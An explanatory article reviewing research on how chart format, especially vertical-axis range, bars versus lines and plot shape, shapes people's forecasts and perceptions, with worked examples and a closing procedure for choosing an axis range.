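# How chart design changes the predictions readers make: axis scale, bars and lines, smoothing and mirroring

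## How people extend a line into the future

People often use charts of past data to predict the future. A sales manager, for example, might use three years of monthly orders to predict next month's. Psychologists call this a judgemental forecast, a prediction that a person makes by looking at past data, without a statistical model. It usually involves extrapolation, or extending a series beyond its last observed point. Experiments since the 1970s show that people extrapolating depart from the pattern in the data in fairly regular ways.

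Some of these departures are format effects, which are differences in readers' judgements caused only by how the same data are drawn. In *Evaluating Line Chart Strategies for Mitigating Density of Temporal Data* (2025), participants forecast the next value of a series from one of four layouts. Predictions were much the same for a standard line chart and a line chart of aggregated data. They differed from these for a trellis chart, which splits the series into small panels, and for a spiral, which winds time around a centre. More familiar charts also produce format effects. ScienceAlert reported an experiment in which over 4,000 people made lower sales forecasts when they saw the past figures as bars.

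A chart's effect on forecasts can be measured before the real outcome is known. Suppose readers of one chart forecast next year's sales at 120 on average, and readers of another chart forecast 135. Both groups had the same numbers, so the choice of chart caused the difference of 15, and at most one of the averages can be right. Finding out which chart led to more accurate forecasts requires either the real outcome or a series whose rule the experimenter knows. Many experiments therefore use artificial data, such as a straight line plus random noise, for which the best forecast is the continuation of the line.

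### Trend damping

When people forecast from data with a trend, they tend to draw a flatter continuation than the trend implies. This tendency, called trend damping, puts their forecasts below the trend line when the series has been rising and above it when the series has been falling.

Suppose a series has risen by 6 units a period and now stands at 100. If the trend holds, it will reach 148 after eight periods. A reader who extends it at 4 units a period expects 132. The error grows by 2 units each period, reaching 8 after four periods and 16 after eight. Someone who needs next month's figure would hardly notice, but someone planning a warehouse over eight periods would underestimate the growth by a third.

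For a long time, the accepted explanation was that people anchor on a number at hand, such as the last data point or the series average, and adjust too little from it. Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested this explanation against two others in *Trend Damping*.

A rival explanation is that damping is an artefact of laboratory experiments. Participants usually forecast from many series in one sitting, with trends that differ in steepness and direction. If they pull each forecast towards the average trend they have seen so far, their forecasts for steep series will be too flat. This would be sensible, because a person who is unsure of a slope reduces their expected error by mixing their estimate of it with the average slope.

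Harvey and Reimers favour the other rival explanation, that people have adapted to patterns of growth in the real world. A population with plenty of food grows exponentially, in proportion to its size: dP/dt = rP. Food and space eventually run short, and a damping term changes the equation to dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K), where K is the population the environment can support. The resulting logistic curve looks exponential at first, then levels off. Tumours, new technologies and donations after natural disasters all tend to follow similar S-shaped curves. People used to these curves would expect a typical rate of growth, and would flatten a steeper series when they extended it.

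They should also steepen a series that is shallower, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. Anti-damping distinguishes the accounts because a reader who moves too little from an anchor can never overshoot the trend.

In the first experiment, which ran online and kept the data of 662 people, each participant saw 20 graphs of a company's past 50 sales figures and clicked on a forecast for each of the next eight periods. The curves followed y = 50 + 300(x/50)^k, so growth slows down when k is below 1, is linear when k = 1, and speeds up when k is above 1. Participants damped most of the accelerating curves, meaning they forecast below the trend, but they forecast above it for the two decelerating curves (k = 0.2 and 0.4). Both errors were larger when the series was noisier. Forecasts also depended on the other graphs a participant saw. Two of the accelerating curves appeared in both of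 the sets that Harvey and Reimers used, and people forecast lower values for them when the other curves in the set were gentle than when they were steep.

In the second experiment, Harvey and Reimers used straight lines and paid participants for accuracy, in case unpaid participants had been lazy. One group saw the five shallowest of eight slopes and the other saw the five steepest, so both groups saw two of the same slopes. The table gives the average slope of the forecasts in pixels per period.

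| True slope | Other lines in the set | Forecast slope, low noise | Forecast slope, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | shallow | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 1.4 | shallow | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| 2.2 | shallow | 2.32 | 2.28 |
| 3.0 | shallow | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| 3.0 | steep | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | shallow | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| 3.8 | steep | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | steep | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | steep | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | steep | 5.42 | 4.89 |

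When the data were noisy, people doubled the shallowest slope and reduced the steepest by about a fifth. The reader in the worked example, who reduces the slope by a third, is therefore less accurate than the average participant here. With high noise, people continued a line with a slope of 3.0 at either 2.78 or 3.51, depending on which other lines they had been looking at. A sales forecaster who works through several products probably lets each product's slope influence the forecast for the next.

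The damping in these results could still have come from the mixture of trends that participants saw in the laboratory, so in the third experiment Harvey and Reimers showed each participant only one series. They excluded people with outlying forecasts, which left 965 of 1,265. Damping still appeared for both straight lines and accelerating curves, so it does not require a mixture of trends. An informal comparison suggests that it was at least as large as before. It was also larger for rising than for falling lines, contrary to most earlier findings.

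The evidence for anti-damping in this third experiment is weaker. It appeared for the decelerating curve only after the exclusions, and there was no significant effect with all 450 participants for that curve included.

Anti-damping in the first two experiments shows that under-adjustment cannot be the full explanation. People might still adjust too little from an anchor while also being drawn towards the other trends in the session. That combination would produce damping when people see a single series, and anti-damping for shallow lines when they see many. Anti-damping from a single series is the direct evidence against it, but that result depends on which participants the analysis excludes. Adaptation is still the neatest explanation of the whole pattern, though the case for it rests partly on ruling out alternatives, and none of the three experiments measured the growth rates that participants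 had experienced in their own lives.

Other studies provide some support for this. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, who asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from a table of the previous four years. Both groups damped the trend, but the Israelis, who had lived through faster inflation, damped it much less. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie compared statistical methods on 1,001 real series and found that damping the trend made longer-range forecasts more accurate. A later forecasting competition with 3,003 series confirmed this.

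Trend damping is clearly an error when an experimenter guarantees that the line will continue. With real data, though, a reader who damps the trend a little may well forecast better than one who extends the line straight, so a chart that removes damping doesn't necessarily improve forecasts.

### The last point and the added noise

People also give the most recent value too much weight. Suppose a series has no trend, its values are independent and scattered around an average of 100, and the last value is 120. The best forecast is 100, because the 120 was luck. People typically forecast something between the two. Harvey and Reimers attribute this to experience as well. Real series tend to be positively autocorrelated, meaning a high value usually follows a high value, so the last value often does help predict the next one. The habit makes forecasts less accurate when the values are independent.

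How much the last point influences people depends on how the data are presented. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, showed 1,620 people the average monthly earnings in a company over 48 or 49 months. Some participants saw the whole series at once. Others clicked a button to show each month in turn, and the earlier months either stayed on the screen or disappeared. Everyone then forecast the next month and estimated the average of all the months. Those who had clicked through the months gave more weight to recent values in both tasks, which improved their forecasts but not their estimates of the average.

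Kusev and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the anchor depends on how the data are shown. Someone who sees the whole series starts from roughly its average, while someone who sees one value at a time starts from the last one. Anchoring therefore remains a possible explanation of how readers forecast from a chart. Most printed charts show the whole series at once, so under this model the older values pull the reader's forecast toward the average.

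People also add noise to their forecasts. When asked for several future values of a jagged series, they tend to draw irregular ups and downs that resemble the past. Psychologists have interpreted this as a sign of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. A jagged forecast looks more like the data but is less accurate, because nobody can know when the next bump will come. If outcomes scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 10, a reader who draws the smooth trend has a typical error of 10, while a reader who adds ups and downs of the same size, unrelated to the real ones, has a typical error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.

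### Growth that compounds

The largest errors in this literature occur when people predict exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor every period. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, define exponential growth bias as the systematic tendency to "linearize" such growth when judging it intuitively. People underestimate exponential growth, often by a wide margin.

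The classic experiments are those of Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, from 1975. In one of them, 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it (Teichman and Zamir, 2022). An example index in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) shows how that can happen. Its values from 1971 to 1975 are 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

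Wagenaar and Sagaria also found a simple formula for people's answers. If the series follows y = e^(bx), where b is the rate of growth, people continue it as if it were y = (αe^(βb))^x. β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account, and α is a general willingness to name large numbers. Someone who extrapolated perfectly would have α = 1 and β = 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw the series as numbers and about 0.04 when they saw it as a graph.

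In the index above, b = 1, so the true series multiplies by 2.72 every year. With those values and α kept at 1, someone reading the numbers multiplies by e^0.2, or 1.22, each year and predicts about 400 for 1980. Someone reading the graph multiplies by 1.04 and predicts about 180.

More data points do not help people predict exponential growth. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so came closer to the truth. This is probably because people look at the differences between neighbouring values, which are larger when fewer values cover the same stretch. The larger differences raised the students' answers overall but did not make them more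 sensitive to the rate of growth, since their β was as close to zero as everyone else's.

Wagenaar and Timmers told participants to assume "that the process goes on uninhibited", but people still fell far short. Their answers therefore can't be justified by the fact that real growth runs into limits, as in a logistic curve.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, judges a seminal early study in this field, still highly cited, to be seriously flawed. But the evidence for the bias does not depend on any single study. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports answers to questions about a spreading disease. At 9% growth a day, 65% of participants showed the bias, and the median answer was 5,000, while the correct answer was 12,923. At 26% a day, 90% showed it, and the median answer was 15,000, while the correct answer was 999,253. When another group was told the doubling time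 (three days) instead of the rate, the median rose to 256,000, about a quarter of the correct answer. People who had been living with epidemic curves did no better at reading them. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study from the COVID-19 period, found that people strongly underestimated growth from graphs with an ordinary axis, and did so much less with a logarithmic one.

### Fitting a line by eye

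Readers have to see a trend before they can extend it, and they see it quickly. In *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?* (2021), Ciccione and Dehaene showed people noisy scatterplots, in some cases for only a tenth of a second, and people could still judge the trend accurately. A later online study of 3,943 people, *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, found that people were faster when trends were steeper and less noisy, but the number of points did not affect their speed. Readers apparently take in the cloud as a whole rather than point by point.

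Ciccione and Dehaene found that the line readers see in a cloud of points follows its main axis, the direction in which the cloud is longest. This is usually not the line that a statistics program would draw. The program normally uses ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Deming regression, in the form relevant here, finds the main axis by measuring the distance from each point at a right angle to the line.

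Five points are enough to show the difference: (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 5), (4, 3) and (5, 4). Both lines pass through the average point, (3, 3). Write Sxx for the sum of squared deviations of x from its average, Syy for the same sum for y, and Sxy for the sum of the products of the two deviations. In this example Sxx = 10, Syy = 10 and Sxy = 6. The slopes are then:

- Least squares: Sxy / Sxx = 6/10 = 0.6
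- Deming: [Syy − Sxx + √((Syy − Sxx)² + 4Sxy²)] / (2Sxy) = 12/12 = 1.0

Each line fits better by the measure it minimizes. The squared vertical distances add up to 6.4 for the least-squares line and 8 for the Deming line, while the squared perpendicular distances add up to 4.7 and 4, respectively.

The Deming line is steeper because of the noise. If the five points lay exactly on a line with slope 0.6, Syy would be 3.6 and both formulas would give 0.6. In this example, vertical scatter raises Syy to 10 without changing Sxx or Sxy. The least-squares slope stays at 0.6 because its formula does not contain Syy. The Deming slope rises because the scatter makes the cloud of points taller, which tilts its main axis upwards. Extended to x = 10, the least-squares line gives 7.2 and the Deming line gives 10.

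The main axis also depends on the chart's proportions. If the same five points appear on a chart twice as tall, the main axis has a slope of about 1.4, measured in the data's units, while the least-squares slope is still 0.6.

Other work mostly agrees. In his 2024–2025 course slides, *La perception des tendances et des courbes*, Dehaene reports that people also follow the Deming line when they place a single dot where the trend would continue, which is almost a forecasting task. In *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2023), people drew the trend with a mouse. According to Dehaene, the main axis described their drawings better than least squares in all four conditions. However, *Beware of Validation by Eye* (2024) cites an experiment by Correll and Heer that found no bias in trends estimated by eye.

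Stray points also move the line. Ciccione, Dehaene and Dehaene (2023), in *Outlier detection and rejection in scatterplots*, showed people clouds of 18 dots in which up to four came from a different trend. When people didn't know this, the stray dots shifted their line as much as they would shift a Deming regression line. A warning reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it.

This steepening is small in a typical time series, so it rarely conflicts with trend damping, even though readers who see too steep a line should forecast too high. The series in Harvey and Reimers's experiments had little noise compared with the size of the plot, so the main axis and least-squares line of each almost coincide. The steepening becomes large only in a wide, loose cloud of points. The tasks also differ, because extending the trend of a scatterplot means describing a shape, while forecasting a company's sales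 also draws on beliefs about companies. That may be why Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that people extended linear trends in scatterplots precisely and with hardly any bias, whereas forecasting experiments often find damping.

### Graphs against tables

*Graphs versus tables* (Harvey and Bolger, 1996) tested whether people forecast better from graphs or from tables of numbers. Participants studied 44 series of 20 points each, half as graphs and half as tables, and forecast the next two points. For series with a trend, forecasts from graphs had smaller errors. People damped trends in both formats, but far more with tables. For series without a trend, forecasts from tables were somewhat more accurate, because people using graphs forecast too high and less consistently. A second experiment with more variable series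 gave very similar results.

With exponential growth, by contrast, people who saw numbers took about five times as much of the growth rate into account as people who saw a graph, though both groups did badly. A plausible reason is that a column of figures such as 20, 55, 148 lets a reader notice that each is nearly three times the one before. On a graph with a linear axis, the early values lie flat along the bottom, and the ratio between them is almost impossible to see. A designer therefore needs to know what kind of growth the data show before choosing between numbers and a graph.

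### Bias and inconsistency

Harvey and Bolger split forecast error into two parts, which let them show that graphs made people's forecasts both too high and less consistent. Constant error, or bias, is the average signed difference between the forecasts and the right answer. Variable error, or inconsistency, is the scatter of the forecasts around their own average. The mean squared error is the square of the constant error plus the square of the variable error.

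If five readers forecast 124, 128, 136, 144 and 148 for the earlier series that should reach 148, their average is 136 and the constant error is −12. The standard deviation of their forecasts is 9.1. The mean squared error is the squared constant error plus the variance, or 144 + 83 = 227, and its square root is about 15.

Constant and variable errors need different remedies. Averaging many readers' forecasts shrinks the variable error but not the constant error. The joint forecast can therefore be smooth and decent even when each reader adds noise, but if everyone damps the trend, the average will be damped too, and it will look more certain. A chart can also reduce one error while increasing the other, and a test that compares only the average forecasts from two charts will miss any change in the scatter.

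Averaging errors across rising and falling series can hide damping. A reader who continues a rise of 6 units per period at only 4 will be 16 units too low after eight periods, and one who does the same with an equal fall will be 16 too high. The constant error, or average signed error, across both series is then zero, and a strong bias looks like random scatter. Harvey and Reimers avoided this in the experiment that mixed rising and falling series by scoring each error according to whether it lay towards the horizontal from the trend line.

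## Choosing the range of the vertical axis

Anyone who draws a chart on a linear scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, has to decide where the vertical axis starts and ends. This determines how much of the plot a given change fills:

share of plot height = change / (axis maximum − axis minimum)

Suppose a company's monthly orders rise steadily from 50 to 55 over five years. On an axis from 0 to 60, the rise fills 5/60 of the height, or 8%. On an axis from 48 to 56, it fills 5/8, or 63%. The second axis is truncated, meaning it starts above zero so that differences fill more of the chart. In a bar chart, truncation also changes the relative heights of the bars. The last bar is 1.1 times as tall as the first on the full axis, which matches the data, but 3.5 times as tall on the truncated one, because only the parts above 48 are visible.

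A taller plot also magnifies the change. With the full axis, the rise takes up 0.7 cm of an 8 cm plot and 1.4 cm of a 16 cm plot.

### Why the forecast can stay the same

A linear axis puts a value y at a height of H × (y − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), where H is the height of the plot. Changing H, the minimum or the maximum shifts or stretches the picture, but a straight line stays straight and every point on its continuation keeps its value. A reader who extends the line of orders with a ruler will therefore read off 60 five years ahead on any linear axis that includes 60. Trend damping need not make the forecast depend on the axis range. A reader who always draws the continuation two-thirds as steep as the data will forecast 58.3 on every such chart.

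Truncation can therefore make a rise look dramatic without changing readers' predictions. Most experiments on truncation have measured how large a change looks, so they provide little direct evidence about forecasts.

The axis can still affect forecasts if readers respond to something that doesn't stretch with the data, such as the space above the line. On the axis from 48 to 56, a reader who has to mark the forecast on the plot can't choose 60, and one who can write down any number may still take the top of the axis as a hint about what is possible. The middle of the axis could also act as an anchor and pull forecasts towards it.

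A truncated axis may also make the trend look less dependable, because it magnifies noise. A monthly fluctuation of 1 order covers under 2% of the height on the full axis and 12.5% on the truncated one.

Readers may also see a different trend, because the main axis of a loose cloud of points tilts when the plot is stretched. With the five points used earlier, doubling the height of the plot moves the main-axis forecast at x = 10 from 10 to about 13.

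Finally, readers may adjust their forecasts towards a typical on-screen slope. In Harvey and Reimers's shallow, low-noise set, people continued a line with a slope of 0.6 at a slope of 0.89, and one with a slope of 3.0 at 2.80. If they were reacting to the slope on the screen, drawing the first line five times as tall would make them continue it at 2.80 too. In the original units, that is a slope of 0.56 instead of 0.89. Harvey and Reimers did not vary the axis, so they did not test this prediction.

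### How large a change looks

There is strong evidence that truncating the vertical axis makes differences between bars look larger. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5% of participants showed this effect. It persisted after the researchers had taught people about truncation, and skill at reading graphs did not predict its size. PhD students were susceptible too. Those in quantitative fields were slightly less susceptible than those in the humanities, but only when nobody had warned them about the axis.

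*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2020) found that people rated changes as greater when the vertical axis started above zero, with no significant difference between bar charts and line charts. Many designers believe that truncation is a problem for bars and much less so for lines. In the experiment, 40 people each saw 48 charts, half of them bar charts and half line charts, and rated on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. The axis ran from 0, 25 or 50 up to 100, and the values changed by 12.5 or 25 points, so the larger change filled 25%, 33% or 50% of the height. Starting the axis at 25 instead of 0 raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and starting it at 50 raised it further.

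To test whether these ratings came from careless reading of the axis, Correll and colleagues ran another experiment in which 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. People's errors in estimating the change did not depend significantly on where the axis started, but they still rated the change as more severe when the axis was more truncated. The sample is small, but the result supports the distinction between appearance and forecast, since the numbers a reader would extrapolate from were about equally accurate wherever the axis started.

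People found it harder to read individual values when the axis started at 25, probably because the midpoint of an axis from 25 to 100 is 62.5, which is an awkward number, while the midpoint of one from 50 to 100 is 75.

### A trial that found less

Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They randomly assigned American adults to see one of two line charts of a growing population of "Bluebeaks", an invented bird living in Denmark. The vertical axis started either at zero or at two standard deviations below the mean. Half the participants read that the bird was endangered, and half that it was damaging the ecosystem. They all then rated the situation on a five-point scale from very bad to very good and estimated the percentage increase, which was actually about 16%. After exclusions, 247 people remained in the analysis.

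The story changed the average rating by 1.86 points, and the axis changed it by only 0.25. The axis effect was no longer statistically significant once the model included graph literacy. Driessen and colleagues concluded that people may be less susceptible to misleading graphs than experts fear.

This is a fair conclusion about opinions. Ratings were about 0.2 points higher with the truncated axis under both stories, so there is no sign that the exaggerated growth made people more alarmed about the harmful bird. If it had affected opinions, it should have raised ratings among readers who thought the growth was good news and lowered them among those who thought it was bad.

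Truncating the axis made the increase look larger. People who saw the full axis estimated an increase of about 19% on average, and people who saw the truncated axis estimated about 29%. In the model without graph literacy, the difference was 9.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.86 to 12.39). The effect remains when literacy is added, although Driessen and colleagues report that it also "vanishes". The larger model lets the effect of the axis vary with literacy, so its coefficient for the axis, 5.68, is the effect on someone with a literacy score of zero. The effect grows by 1.96 for each point, and the average score was about 1.74, so the effect on an average participant is 5.68 + 1.96 × 1.74, or 9.1 percentage points. The coefficient loses significance because hardly anyone scored near zero, which makes the effect at that score very uncertain.

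Like the other two experiments, the trial found that truncation makes a change look larger. It differs only in its result on opinions, which the other two did not measure. Driessen and colleagues suggest that they may have found a smaller effect than earlier work because they used lines rather than bars, but Correll and colleagues' comparison of lines and bars makes that unlikely. A better explanation is that readers base their opinion of the growth on the story, which is about an invasive species, however steep the growth looks.

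### Effects on forecasts

The best evidence that the range of the axis can change forecasts comes from Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*. They gave 350 MBA students 18 time series that differed in trend, randomness and how they appeared on the graph, and found that the presentation significantly affected the students' forecasts. Theochari (2013), in *Judgmental Forecasting from Graphs and from Experience*, reports that the more space there was above a series with a linear trend, the higher people's forecasts tended to be. This would happen if readers avoided placing forecasts near the edge of a plot, or if their forecasts drifted towards its middle.

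Later experiments found little or no effect, though none of them repeated this test. Huber and Huber (2018), in *Scale matters*, showed 193 students charts of ten years' performance for invented investments, either as bars of yearly returns or as a line of prices. Each chart had either a narrow axis that the data nearly filled or a wider one. For the returns, the wide axis covered three times the range of the narrow one. The axis had no systematic effect on the students' forecasts, which mostly followed the latest return.

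This does not contradict the 1989 result, for two reasons. First, the wide axis added room both above and below the data, so students had no reason to forecast higher rather than lower. Second, the students entered their forecasts as numbers, and the price charts displayed the last price in a corner. A reader who starts from a printed number and types another depends less on the chart than one who marks a point on it.

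Theochari did have people mark their forecasts on the plot. In two online experiments with 90 and 110 participants, people saw 30 days of a share price and clicked where they expected it to be on each of the next five. Half of the charts were the same width as the others but half as tall. The average error was slightly larger on the short charts (1.51 against 1.47 in the first experiment and 2.39 against 2.25 in the second), but neither difference was significant. An earlier study by Lawrence and O'Connor also found that plot height had no effect on accuracy.

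Theochari used only series without trends in these height experiments, because changing the height would also have changed how steep a trend looked. That makes sense for her question, but it leaves open whether making a trend look steeper changes how readers extend it, which is what a chart designer most needs to know.

Theochari also fitted a line to each participant's five forecasts. The line's slope and starting level depended on the height of the plot, in opposite directions for the two types of series she used. She says the reasons are unclear. The thesis reports this pattern in both experiments, but the average slopes it prints for the two experiments are identical in all four conditions. This looks like a copying error, so the second experiment only weakly confirms the first.

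### Perceived risk and the width of intervals

Axis range has a clearer effect on how uncertain the future looks. Huber and Huber's students rated most investments as riskier on the narrow axis, although the returns were the same. Only investments with steadily positive returns seemed safe on either axis. For the rest, 10 of 12 comparisons had p-values of 0.02 or less. Surprise probably doesn't explain this, because the instructions had warned students that the axis might change. The students' willingness to invest hardly changed, with no significant difference in 14 of 16 comparisons.

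Students had larger problems when they compared two charts side by side. When both charts showed equally volatile investments on different axes, students named the one on the narrow axis as riskier in 21% to 49% of answers, depending on the trend and type of chart, and the other in only 2% to 9%. When one investment was six times as volatile as the other, students failed to identify it as riskier 13% of the time if the axes matched, and 29% of the time if each axis was fitted to its own data. Students also tended to think that a rising investment was more profitable on the narrow axis and that a falling one was more profitable on the wide axis, where its losses looked smaller.

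This matters because charting software usually fits each axis to its own data. Huber and Huber note that European Union rules for investor information documents forbid an axis that compresses the bars so much that fluctuations become hard to distinguish. Following that rule helps readers see the ups and downs of one fund but makes it harder to compare two funds.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Lawrence and O'Connor tested whether the height of a plot changes the intervals people give. They drew charts at three heights. The largest filled three-quarters of an A4 page, and each of the others was half the height of the next largest. Theochari reports that people expected larger future changes and gave wider intervals when the plot was smaller. Huber and Huber say the same work shows that large plots lead to intervals that are too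 narrow.

Magnifying the data made investments seem riskier in one experiment but made people's ranges narrower in the other. Both could happen if readers think partly in centimetres. Suppose an axis covers 40 units and a reader marks a range 2 cm above and below the forecast. On a plot 16 cm tall, each centimetre stands for 2.5 units, so the range is ±5, while on a plot 8 cm tall it is ±10. A reader who adjusted fully for the height would mark only 1 cm on the shorter plot, and one who adjusted partly would mark between 1 and 2 cm. The same reader could also judge the series riskier on the taller plot because its wiggles are larger.

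The experiments used different charts and questions, so this is only a possible way to reconcile their results. If it is right, a designer can't assume that an alarming chart will lead readers to allow for a wide range of outcomes.

### The dispute over zero

The best-known advice on axis range is to start at zero. Its classic defence is Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954). Huff admits that a truncated chart with correct labels falsifies nothing "except the impression that it gives", but he thinks a hasty reader takes away that impression.

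The case for starting the axis at zero is strongest for bar charts. A bar shows a value by its length, so a bar twice as long should stand for twice as much. Correll and colleagues reproduce a Fox News chart in which a tax rate rises by 4.6 percentage points, to 1.13 times its earlier level, but the second bar is about six times as tall as the first. A fixed rule of starting at zero also prevents designers from choosing the range that best suits their argument.

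The case against always starting the axis at zero is strongest for temperature. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, open with a chart of global average temperature from the magazine *National Review*, whose axis extends down to 0°F and makes the warming almost invisible. Zero is an arbitrary point on both the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Suppose the average rises from 57°F to 59°F, or about 13.9°C to 15°C. The change fills 3% of an axis from 0 to 60°F and 7% of an axis from 0 to 16°C. On the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, it fills 0.4% of an axis from 0 to 290. Starting at zero makes the same warming look different on each scale, and none of the three charts helps a reader judge whether a rise of 2°F is large for a planet.

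In a blog post, the software company Tableau (2020) nicknamed the camps. "Anathemists" think truncating the axis is always wrong, and "Line Chart Exceptionists" object to it only for bars. The exceptionists argue that a line shows values by position and slope, which don't depend on a visible zero. This is a good argument about what the marks mean, but the experiment with bars and lines suggests that the choice between them makes little difference to how large a change looks.

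Long and Kay shift the question to what readers will do with the chart. A truncated axis preserves the order of gaps: if one gap between two bars is larger than another, it is larger wherever the axis starts. It doesn't always preserve the order of percentage changes. Suppose product A grows from 60 to 80 and product B from 50 to 60. A grows faster, by 33% against 20%. If the axis starts at 45, the visible parts of A's bars are 15 and 35 units tall, a ratio of 2.3, and those of B's are 5 and 15, a ratio of 3. Now B looks as if it grew faster. The order flips when the starting point t makes the two ratios equal:

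20 / (60 − t) = 10 / (50 − t), so t = 40

When the axis is truncated at a value below 40, the bars exaggerate both growth rates but keep them in the right order, which Long and Kay call monotonic truncation. When it is truncated above 40, the bars put the growth rates in the wrong order, so the truncation is non-monotonic.

The study tested both monotonic and non-monotonic truncation on 122 people, with about 30 assigned to each of four tasks. Neither kind made a clear difference when people chose the larger of two gaps. When they chose the larger percentage change, non-monotonic truncation lowered the probability of a correct answer by 12.5 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 19.5), while monotonic truncation did no harm. Truncation had only small effects on numerical estimates. Non-monotonic truncation increased errors in estimating a gap by about 0.6 units, and 52% of all gap estimates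 were exactly right.

Forecasters compare values both by difference and by ratio. Truncating the axis should not affect someone who thinks that orders rise by 5 every five years, because that judgement uses differences. But truncated bars may give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know which of two products is growing faster in percentage terms. Long and Kay advise against a fixed truncated axis when the designer doesn't know which comparison readers will make.

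### Setting the range in standard deviations

If neither zero nor the edge of the data is always the right place to start the axis, designers need another standard for how large a change should look. *Graph Construction* (Witt, 2019) proposes the standard deviation. Psychologists commonly call a difference between two groups big if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations. Witt recommends an axis that covers about 1.5 standard deviations, centred on the overall mean, so that a difference of 0.8 standard deviations fills 53% of the height and a small one of 0.3 fills 20%.

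She tested the idea in five experiments with 9 to 20 students each. The students saw bar or line charts of invented memory scores, with a standard deviation of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and judged whether each chart showed no effect or a small, medium or big one. When the axis ran from 0 to 100, where even a big effect fills only 8% of the height, they called 86% of effects absent or small. When the axis just fitted the data, they called 49% of effects big. They were most accurate and least biased when the axis spanned one to two standard deviations.

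So a full axis can mislead readers, just as a truncated one can. But the correct answers in these experiments come from a convention in psychology, and Witt says her rule does not apply in fields where the standard deviation is unknown or irrelevant. She also leaves open whether designers should use it for bars, since she could not tell from her task whether students thought one bar was, say, twice as large as another.

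The rule doesn't work for a series with a strong trend either. If a series rises steadily from 0 to 100, its standard deviation is about 29, so an axis of 1.5 standard deviations would span 43 units and cut off more than half of the data. For a forecast chart, it makes more sense to base the axis on how much the series has changed in the past over periods as long as the forecast. If orders have typically moved by 6 in five years, a move of 6 in a five-year forecast should look ordinary.

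Driessen and colleagues cite Witt's work for where the axis starts on their misleading chart. Starting an axis two standard deviations below the mean can therefore count as good practice or as distortion, depending on whether readers should compare a change with the usual variation or with the total.

### Warnings and second charts

Some designers warn readers that an axis is truncated by drawing a break in the axis and the bars, or by fading out the bottom of each bar to suggest that it continues. Correll and colleagues tested both methods on 32 people and found that neither reliably reduced the perceived size of the change. The result was borderline (p = 0.05), so a small benefit is possible, but the effect of truncation clearly remained. The lesson about truncation in Yang and colleagues' studies did not remove the effect either.

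Showing readers a second chart seems to work better than warning them. In *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues compared four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated axes. All four helped, and showing an accurate version of the chart helped most. On a screen, readers can switch between the two charts. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (2019) explores interactive charts that use an animation to connect the close-up to the full range. In print, a small chart with the full axis can sit next to the main one.

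### The shape of the plot

The steepness of a line depends on the width of the plot as well as its height. On a plot 16 cm wide and 8 cm tall, the line for the five years of orders rises at 2° with an axis from 0 to 60 and at 17° with an axis from 48 to 56. Doubling the plot's height increases the 17° angle to 32°. With the axis from 0 to 60, the plot would have to be 60 cm tall for the line to rise at 17°.

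A chart's aspect ratio is the ratio of its width to its height. The statistician William Cleveland and his colleagues proposed choosing it so that the typical segment of a line lies at about 45°, because people compare slopes more accurately around that angle than when all the lines are nearly flat or nearly vertical. Correll and colleagues note that methods like this usually assume that the axis covers the range of the data and need not include zero.

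The 45° rule makes changes in slope easier to see, such as growth slowing in the final year, which should help readers decide which part of the past to project forward. But the rule was not designed to make forecasts accurate, and the experiments that halved the plot's height found no effect on accuracy for series without a trend. It is a reasonable default for a single line chart, as long as related charts keep the same proportions.

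### A procedure for setting the range

The steps below start with the space for future values because room above the data is the only feature of the range with evidence of a direct effect on forecasts. They continue the example of orders rising from 50 to 55.

1. Decide what readers will judge. For a forecast in units, a line chart with a truncated axis is usually acceptable. If they will compare percentage growth from bars, start at zero.

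2. List the values that the future could plausibly take. Look up the largest rise and fall in the longer history over a period as long as the forecast. If orders have risen by as much as 12 in five years and fallen by as much as 6, the next five years could plausibly end anywhere from 49 to 67.

3. Choose round limits that hold both the past data and those values, with a small margin. Here, 45 to 70 works. The room above and below the line then reflects the history of the series instead of the software's default.

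4. Calculate the share of the height that a few changes fill. On this axis, the past rise fills 5/25, or 20%, and a wobble of 1 order fills 4%. If a change that nobody cares about fills half of the plot, widen the range. If an important change is hard to see, narrow the range as far as step 3 allows or make the plot taller.

5. See what including zero would cost. On an axis from 0 to 70, the rise still fills 7%, which may be enough if readers need to see it against the total. Always include zero for bars. For temperatures and other quantities with an arbitrary zero, use a meaningful reference instead, such as a long-run average.

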